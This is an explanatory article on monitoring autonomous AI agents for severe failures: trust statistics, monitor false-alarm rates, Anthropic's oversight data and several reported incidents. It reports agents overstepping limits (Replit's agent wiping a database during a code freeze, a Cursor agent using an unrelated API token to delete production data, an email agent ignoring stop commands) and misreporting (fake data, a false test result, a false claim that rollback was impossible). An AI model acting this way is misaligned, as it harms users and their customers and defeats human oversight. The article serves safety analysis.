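# Monitoring for severe failures of autonomous AI agents, and the signs that users' trust in them is misplaced

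## What misplaced trust in an AI agent means, and why a clean record proves little

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that can use tools to run code, change files, send messages or spend money. It works through a task in many steps, whereas a chatbot would only write an answer. Users can have the agent ask for approval before each action, or they can switch on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study by the AI company Anthropic, which found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

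The concern is about rare failures. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's production database, the live data the business ran on, during a freeze on all changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Whether a user in that position has trusted an agent too much depends on how often such agents fail, how badly, and what the agent had permission to access. A user's own run of good sessions is very little evidence of any of this.

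### Trust, reliance and reliability

Autonomy is how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next. Wang and colleagues treat it as a property of how people deploy an agent. The same model on the same task has far more autonomy when its user reads only the final report than when the user approves every command.

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, separates trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of handing a job to the machine, which also depends on workload and self-confidence. A programmer who turns on auto-approve may have full confidence in the agent or may just be short of time. Counts of auto-approved sessions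 therefore measure reliance and are weaker evidence of trust.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already named the ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying too much on a machine, which can make people monitor it badly. Disuse is neglecting a machine that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers.

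Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the machine can do. Misplaced trust in an agent means relying on it more than its reliability justifies for the task and permissions at hand. Someone who runs an agent in a scratch folder can tolerate one bad deletion in 250 sessions, but the same error rate may be unacceptable if the agent can write to a customer database.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) uses "misplaced trust" more widely, to cover both too much trust and too little, and measures it. Its software estimates a user's trust from behaviour and ratings, estimates the system's trustworthiness from technical evidence, and subtracts the second figure from the first. A gap above a chosen threshold counts as over-trust. Both figures are hard to estimate because the software can't observe either quantity directly.

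*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) identifies four components of reliability, borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence tracks its success, and safety is how bad the consequences are when it fails. According to the paper, all four are independent of capability, so an agent can solve harder problems than its predecessor without being more reliable.

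### Severe failures and the signs that come before them

A severe failure is an unintended action whose harm is large, hard to undo, or falls on people outside the task. An ordinary error, such as a program that does not run or a wrong date in a draft, takes the user a few minutes to correct. Whether an error is severe depends on the circumstances as much as on the action. For example, deleting a folder is an ordinary error if a backup exists, but may be a severe failure if none does. Wang and colleagues collected 695 documented incidents. Some of those involving highly autonomous agents harmed people who had never used the agent, and in others nobody could reverse what the agent had done.

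The frequency and severity of an agent's failures should be assessed separately. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score from the probability that an agent breaks a constraint multiplied by the expected severity when it does. They leave this score out of their overall reliability figure because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

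A near miss is an action that would have been a severe failure if nothing had stopped it. For example, a user might refuse a command that would have wiped a disk, or the agent might lack the password it needed. Near misses are among the most useful evidence because they reveal a dangerous tendency without causing harm, but studies of incidents can easily leave them out. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidate incidents because the agent had caused no failure or harm. That rule was sensible for their purpose, but it also excludes near misses.

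Near misses are one kind of early sign, a sign that someone could observe before any harm occurs. Other early signs include an agent failing at a task it completed the day before, an agent accessing files outside its assignment without doing anything harmful with them, and a user approving commands faster than anyone could read them. Late signs, such as missing data, a stopped service, or a complaint from a stranger, appear only after harm. They are hard to dispute, but they come with a detection delay, the time between the harmful action and the responsible party learning of it. Early signs are easier to dispute because an erratic agent may never do serious damage, and a user who wants to keep working has an incentive to dismiss them.

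### What a run of clean sessions can show

Surgeons faced this statistical problem long before users of AI agents did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a rule from the statistician Hanley to doctors who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in some procedure. If an event has occurred in none of n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

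Suppose an agent fails severely with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent. The chance of n clean sessions is then (1 − p)^n. The upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since at any higher rate a clean record would be even less likely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for n above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

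After 750 clean sessions the bound is 0.4%, or one severe failure in every 250 sessions, which is far from proof of safety. A user who runs ten sessions a day would need about eight years without a severe failure to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000.

| Clean sessions in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of such a run if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 99% |
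| 750 | 0.4% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

The right-hand column shows how the same agent can look safe to a user and dangerous to a firm, even when both report their experience accurately. If the true rate of severe failure is 1 in 10,000 sessions, a user has about a 93% chance of seeing none in 750 sessions. A firm that runs 10,000 sessions a day should expect about one a day.

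Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major vascular injury with loss of a limb or death, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% of procedures. The rule is also used in drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that no trial participant showed.

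Aviation works with far lower failure rates. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, it notes, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. No pilot flies enough hours to confirm or refute a rate this low.

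*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to bounds, such as the 3/n rule, that ignore what people knew beforehand, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". The objection has some merit for agents. A user may know how the developer tested the product, or how thousands of other people have fared with it, and there is no good reason to ignore that knowledge.

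Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian method, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence, but the result is about as discouraging. For an observer who begins in ignorance, a failure-free period of any length gives only an even chance that an equally long one will follow, so 750 clean sessions give even odds that the next 750 will also be clean. (The 93% in the table is higher because it assumes a known failure rate of 1 in 10,000, while the ignorant observer must allow for much worse rates.) A strong prior changes the answer, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the prior. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing must essentially believe that figure before the test begins.

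### Changes that break the sum

All of this arithmetic assumes that p stays the same from session to session. People who use agents change it constantly, often without noticing.

An agent's clean record becomes weaker evidence of its safety when the model inside it is replaced. Littlewood and Strigini warn that when engineers repair a fault in safety-critical software, there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make the program. The only way they see to gain confidence in the repaired version is to run it for a long time without a failure. Replacing an agent's model is a far larger change than repairing one fault. Experience with the old model is still some evidence about the new one if the two are similar, but Littlewood and Strigini could find no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

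A new task has much the same effect. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and note that the same operating system is far more reliable at some sites than at others. A clean record on small bug fixes is therefore poor evidence that an agent can safely move a company's data to a new server. Repetition weakens the record too. If most of the 750 sessions were the same weekly chore, they amount to far fewer than 750 independent trials.

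New permissions change how much damage a mistake can do. An agent that cannot reach the production database will never delete it, however many sessions it runs, so its record doesn't show whether it would delete the database once it had access. Switching to auto-approve also gives the agent new permissions. The earlier record was clean partly because the user refused some commands, and under auto-approve such commands would run.

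Lee and See describe trust as having high specificity when it follows the capability of a particular function at a particular time, and low specificity when it reflects the whole system or its long-term average. A user's trust has low specificity if it carries over from last month's model to the current one, or from a harmless task to a dangerous one.

A clean record can also mean that failures happened but nobody noticed them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing the harms of medical treatments, tells reviewers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make a related point about software. Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical, so the doubt is now whether the test oracle, the mechanism that decides if a run has failed, can be trusted. For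 someone using an agent on auto-approve, the oracle is mostly their own attention. As that attention falls, they mistake more failed sessions for clean ones, so the record looks better even if the agent fails just as often.

### Where to monitor, and how many alerts to expect

If experience reveals so little, someone has to look for severe failures on purpose. There are three places to do it.

An action check is an automatic judgement on a single action before it runs. It can turn a severe failure into a near miss by blocking the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a check in commercial use that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones while Claude looks for another route.

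In a session review, a person or an automated system reads through a whole run, either while it is happening or soon after. The review can catch a pattern that no single action reveals, such as a series of innocent-looking commands that together copy private data to an outside server. The reviewer may also be able to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, although this text may not show everything that drives the action. Some of the harm may already have happened by the time of the review.

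A retrospective search scans stored transcripts for failures that nobody noticed at the time. These transcripts record agents' instructions, reasoning, actions and results. The search comes too late to prevent the harm it uncovers, but it can shorten the detection delay. It can also find forgotten near misses that serve as early signs of the next failure.

Each of these monitors has two error rates. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags. For a monitor that judges whole sessions, the rates are shares of sessions instead. How many alerts are real depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is how common harmful cases are. For severe failures, the base rate is tiny.

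If 10 of a million sessions contain a severe failure, a monitor with a 10% miss rate catches 9 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is correct. A person spending five minutes on each alert would need more than 800 hours to read them all.

Catching every failure would barely help the person reading the alerts, who would have 10 real ones to find instead of 9. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts beside the 9 real ones. *The First Positive* makes the same point with a medical test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Raising the test's false-positive rate from zero to 1 in 13,000 cuts the share of positive results that are correct from 100% to 4.9%. If the test also misses a tenth of real cases, the share falls only slightly further, to 4.5%.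 The miss rate still matters to the people harmed by missed failures, but whether anyone can act on the alerts depends on the false-alarm rate.

People start to ignore a monitor whose alarms are nearly always false. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that many occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the hazard's base rate. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect warning systems, calls this response to false alarms the cry-wolf effect and adds that designers cause even more false alarms when they try to keep the miss rate low for a rare hazard.

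A second monitor could reread the flagged sessions to filter out false alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would cut the 10,000 false alerts to about 100 and keep 8 of the 9 real ones. In practice, the two monitors would probably make some of the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. The combined versions failed less often than a single one, but the gain was much smaller than it would have been if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and a transcript that looks suspicious to one monitor for no good reason may well look suspicious to another.

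The effect of a false-alarm rate also depends on how many judgements a monitor makes. If an agent takes 100 actions in a session, an action check with a 1% false-alarm rate will block one harmless action per session on average, and an annoyed user may switch it off. A retrospective search with the same rate interrupts nobody, so its operator can accept more false alarms, as long as reviewers have time to read them.

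## How users' supervision of Claude Code changes with experience

The company that runs an agent can use its logs to measure how much freedom people give the agent and how often they step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) does this with millions of interactions from two sources.

Claude Code gives the fuller view because Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish, including approvals and interruptions. But it is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software. The other source is Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't link their requests into sessions, so the researchers analysed each tool call (a single action, such as running a command or sending an email) in isolation. If a customer has someone check the agent's work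 later, Anthropic doesn't see that check. Privacy constraints also kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

### Approvals, interruptions and long turns

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic defines a turn as the period from when Claude starts work until it stops because it has finished, has a question, or has been interrupted by the user.

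The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out had averaged about five a day, so the figures at that level describe very heavy users. People who were disappointed with Claude may have stopped using it long before then. Some of the rise in auto-approval could therefore be due to these people leaving, even if no user became more trusting. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

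Turn length is a rougher measure of autonomy. The median turn stayed near 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models can't fully explain it and that growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

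The figure fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and that people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. If a change in users can shorten the longest turns, an earlier change could have lengthened them, which weakens the case that growing trust did.

Long turns may also contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a software vendor's study of Claude Code at client companies, found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length was 94 minutes, including idle time. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

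### Anthropic's staff and its API customers

Among Anthropic employees, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic (2025) found an earlier decline in 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025, with the average number of human turns falling from 6.2 to 4.1. The longest chain of actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2, and tasks became somewhat harder. These employees have early access to new models and work at the company that builds them, so they are a poor guide to how other people use agents.

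Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the API. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is an upper bound. In manual checks of the classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for an instruction from a person. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

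The 0.8% still amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. The classifier labeled each action based on the tool call and its context, which may not show whether a backup exists. It may also have counted simulated actions as real, because Anthropic can't always tell a security test from live use.

### Permission settings in August 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts. It reported that users were approving 97% of the prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

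Many users had also turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Most of these users' rules covered every command to an interpreter such as Python. Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing everything, since a Python script can delete files as easily as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

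The February figures for full auto-approve therefore probably understate how much runs without users seeing it. A session can count as manually approved even if the user let most of the important commands run without checking them. The 97% figure excludes all actions that never produced a prompt.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts. In an announcement that argues for replacing the prompts, Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users approve them by reflex. Anthropic's stronger evidence is a trial with 1,053 paid testers, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

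The rejected plans show that users do read some of what Claude shows them, although a user may reject a plan simply because they want different software. Users can also supervise Claude in ways that approval counts don't measure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)*, a study of software developers, found that developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the work, and continue through later verification.

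Approval settings have since become a weaker sign of what users want. From 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans run with the automatic check by default, so a later rise in auto-approval may reflect the default more than users' trust.

### Watching from a distance, or no longer looking

Anthropic concludes from the February data that as users gain experience, they switch from approving every step to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The alternative explanation is that many of them stopped watching, and interruptions rose for other reasons.

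Users have many other reasons to interrupt Claude. Anthropic accepts that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Among 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, the most common cause (32%) was the user wanting to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, hung or did too much. Some of the corrections may have stopped dangerous actions, but danger itself was not among the common causes.

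Anthropic also plots auto-approval and interruptions separately, so the curves don't show whether users interrupt the sessions they auto-approve. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approve and are never interrupted. If users interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%, and all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall interruption rate is still 9%. Separate interruption rates for auto-approved sessions would show whether this is happening.

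Surveys of developers who use several agents give some support to both readings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 such developers, of whom 79% used Claude Code, 59% GitHub Copilot's agent mode and about half OpenAI's Codex. Most (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 practitioners about permissions. Of these, 69.2% interrupted or redirected agents, but 33.6% had become less careful about permission requests over time and 20.6% approved them by default.

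What people watch for may explain the mixture. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not statistically significantly less likely than the rest to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% against 67%). Developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

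These answers suggest that many users still steer the work but no longer check individual actions for danger. But both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

Users may also have good reasons to supervise less closely. Several practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. Neither of Anthropic's sets of figures separates these sessions from those with access to a live system.

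### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Independent logs don't show the same rise in interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over time. Meanwhile, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50%. These trends are measured by calendar date, not by each user's experience, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's curve. They do show that people can hand over much more of the coding without interrupting more often.

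The two datasets also differ in how often Claude checks with its user. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and presents these pauses as a form of oversight. In *SWE-chat*, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it.

These users objected after the agent had finished far more often than they interrupted it. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. That is a lot of supervision, and it works well for code, which a developer can fix before using it, but it comes too late if the agent has already deleted a database.

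Baumann and colleagues also found that commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when a human and an agent shared the writing. Users objected about equally often in both cases, as one would expect if supervision did not keep up with risk. However, the counts come from a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, and the projects may differ in other ways.

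Other results suggest that less intervention can be warranted. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into repeatable tests with a simulated user, and finds that better-performing agents need fewer corrections. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, finds that Claude takes more actions per prompt when users have more expertise in the task (12 for experts, 5 for novices). Sessions rated intermediate or higher in expertise reached verified success 28–33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. However, verified success means evidence such as passing tests or committed code, so a session could count as a success even if the agent also copied a password to a public site. This study, from June, did not update the February figures on auto-approval and interruptions.

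### Testing whether less supervision is warranted

Logging when users interrupt harmful actions would help test whether experienced users are watching effectively. For each harmful action, the log could record whether the user stopped it, found the damage afterwards, or never found it. If they are watching effectively, the share of harmful actions they stop in time should not fall as auto-approval spreads. If they have stopped looking, more harmful actions will be discovered only after the damage is done, and more often by other people.

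The February study didn't measure harm, so it can't provide this comparison. Anthropic has since shown that a developer can measure it. In May and June 2026, it used a model to grade flagged sessions for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Combining such grades with the times of interruptions would make it much easier to distinguish between the two readings.

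Another sign of misplaced trust is that users' interventions fall much faster than the agent's mistakes. Users should need to correct an agent less often as it makes fewer mistakes, but a steeper drop in interventions means that a larger share of the mistakes gets past them.

Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The error rates below are invented, based on the assumptions that Claude made 6 errors per session in August and that every intervention corrected one error.

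| Errors per session in December | Fall in errors since August | Share of errors corrected in December | Uncorrected errors per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 39% | 90% | 0.4 |
| 4.8 | 20% | 69% | 1.5 |
| 6.0 | none | 55% | 2.7 |

On these assumptions, users corrected 90% of errors in August and missed 0.6 per session. If errors had also fallen by 39%, users would have corrected the same share and missed fewer. If errors had fallen by 35%, to 3.9 per session, users would have missed as many as in August. If errors had fallen by only 20%, users would have missed 1.5 per session, two and a half times as many as in August, even though the agent made fewer errors. In practice, people also intervene to add information or because they change their minds, so a real test would have to count corrections separately from other interventions.

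The doubled success rate doesn't show how much failures fell, because Anthropic's post does not give the starting and ending rates. If success rose from 20% to 40%, failures fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60% of tasks. If it rose from 40% to 80%, failures fell by two thirds. Failures would have fallen by at least 39%, as interventions did, only if the initial success rate was about 28% or higher. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average per session.

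A comparison based on all errors could still hide a rise in severe failures, because most of the errors users correct are ordinary. Suppose a constant 100 sessions in a million contain an action that would cause a severe failure. If users previously stopped half of those actions, and their chance of stopping one fell by 39%, as their interventions did, they would now stop about 31. Severe failures would rise from 50 to about 69 per million sessions, even as the average user saw fewer mistakes than before.

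## Coding agents that deleted production data or took services down

Usage logs record how often people step in, but not what happens when an agent destroys something and nobody stops it. In three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents reportedly deleted live data or a live system during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Most of the evidence comes from interested parties, namely two founders who lost data and companies defending their products.

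### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds and runs an app from instructions in plain English. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, tried it in July 2025. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his enthusiastic early posts. He built a prototype in a few hours, and by 17 July he had spent over $600 beyond his subscription on his latest project.

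On 18 July he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check that a piece of code works. He had ordered a code freeze, which Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent still ran commands that erased the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

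Lemkin imposed the freeze only through an instruction in the chat. The software did not enforce it, and the agent kept the same technical permissions as before. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the production database, and the team had not realised that the preview and development versions of the app shared that database.

Lemkin noticed the loss himself when he returned to the project, so it went undetected for at most the time between two sessions. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier saved state was impossible. But the rollback worked, and he recovered the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that he still lost around 100 hours of working time.

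The agent had already ignored instructions and invented results, which was the early sign. An erratic agent may never delete anything, but these mistakes were good evidence that the freeze was unreliable, because it depended entirely on the agent following an instruction. Lemkin resumed work on 19 July. The next day, the agent broke another freeze seconds after he had posted that nobody could enforce one on such a service.

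Lemkin also said he had warned the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS". In SaaStr's account, the warnings were about the freeze, but in The Register's, they were about a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. In both accounts, repeating the instruction had not worked.

### Amazon's Kiro and the December 2025 outage

Much less is public about an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that cited people familiar with the matter. According to the report, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Kiro change a system that customers use in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours and affected Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking AWS spending, in one of the company's two regions in mainland China.

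Rebuilding an environment from scratch can be a sensible repair on a test system, but on a live one it takes the service down until the rebuild is finished. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes changes, according to *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. In this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

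Amazon blames what it calls a brief interruption on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions assigned to a user or program). It argues in its statement that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. The company calls the involvement of AI a coincidence in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did or deny that it deleted the environment. Kiro could have chosen a destructive repair, and a misconfigured role could have given it the permissions to carry that out. Amazon gives neither the engineers' instructions nor Kiro's report of its actions, so outsiders can't tell whether Kiro disobeyed anyone. Amazon also doesn't say how the interruption was detected, but it received no customer inquiries, which suggests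 that its own staff or monitoring detected it. It says the event didn't affect storage or databases, and nobody has reported a loss of customer data.

Both accounts call for some caution because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon sells Kiro. Amazon also called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, reports Amazon's position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which leaves open the possibility of an internal incident.

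The early sign was Kiro's inherited permissions. Before Kiro ran any commands, someone could have compared what its role allowed with what the task required and seen that the role allowed more. This check would have worked however good Kiro's record was. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### PocketOS's database and backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

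The agent ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent's single command deleted the production database within nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old.

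Crane says the agent broke both Cursor's safety rules and his project's own. One rule, as the agent quoted it, was never to guess. Another banned destructive or irreversible commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent broke the purpose of that rule more clearly than its wording.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion. That would have been excellent for a slow failure, but this one did all its damage in seconds. The harm also reached people who had never used the agent. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping those businesses, which were his customers, reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

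The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, as an employee explained in a blog post (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane had his data back by Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

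Before it did any harm, the agent met an obstacle and went looking outside its task for a credential, which was a warning sign. The deletion took seconds, too little time for a person to react, so the sign would mainly have been useful to an automatic check that could block the next command. Agents work around errors all the time, so a check that flagged every workaround would raise far too many false alarms, but one limited to the use of credentials from unrelated files would probably raise far fewer.

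Crane also lists earlier public complaints about Cursor. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug.

### A mailbox deleted while its owner watched

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported a similar failure with OpenClaw, an AI agent she used to manage her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She then connected it to her main inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing without her approval. It deleted more than 200 emails anyway.

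Yue noticed while it was happening, but wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page also describes an agent that continued despite stop commands, but only as having "tried to delete" emails. These accounts are all based on Yue's own posts. She is a credible witness to what happened in her inbox, but nobody else appears to have confirmed the details.

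The agent's clean record on Yue's smaller, low-stakes inbox was weak evidence of how it would handle her main one. Her experience also shows that stepping in only when something goes wrong, as Anthropic believes experienced users do, works only if the user can stop the agent. Someone who plans to supervise from a phone can test the stop command on a harmless task first.

### What the agents reported about their own actions

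The most dangerous false statement Replit's agent made was its claim, after the deletion, that a rollback was impossible. If Lemkin had accepted this, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which would explain the error without any intent to deceive. The correct information was easy to find, as The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide described rollback as reversing database changes too. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

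The reported exchanges show that the agent misreported its earlier work and, after admitting the deletion, misled Lemkin about the remedy. They don't support SaaStr's further accusation that it tried to conceal the deletion. In The Register's chronology, the fake data and the false test result came before the deletion, and when Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, it said yes.

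Both agents also wrote confessions. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. The agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details, since some of them came from the chatbot itself.

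That caution applies more to the agent's reasons than to its actions. A model that answers such a question generates new text from the transcript and from the way the user asked. It can reread the commands it ran, so it may describe them correctly, but its explanation of why it ran them may be just a plausible story. At PocketOS, Railway confirmed the command and the token found on the user's machine, but could not confirm that the agent had guessed anything about staging.

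An apology is also poor evidence that an agent will behave better. Replit's agent admitted violating Lemkin's explicit instructions, then broke the next freeze within days.

Users can check many of an agent's claims against records the agent didn't write, by running the tests themselves, querying the database, or reading the hosting company's log. The share of claims that fail these checks is an early sign of misplaced trust, and Lemkin had this sign before he lost any data. The sign matters most for users who read only the final report, because a false report can hide the failure from them.

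### The agent's judgement or its access

Railway and Amazon both emphasise access. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's system honoured the agent's request just as it would have for an automated script. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been granted a token with full permissions. Crane blames the agent for ignoring its rules, but calls Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's.

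It helps to split the chance of a destructive deletion into two factors:

P(deletion) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

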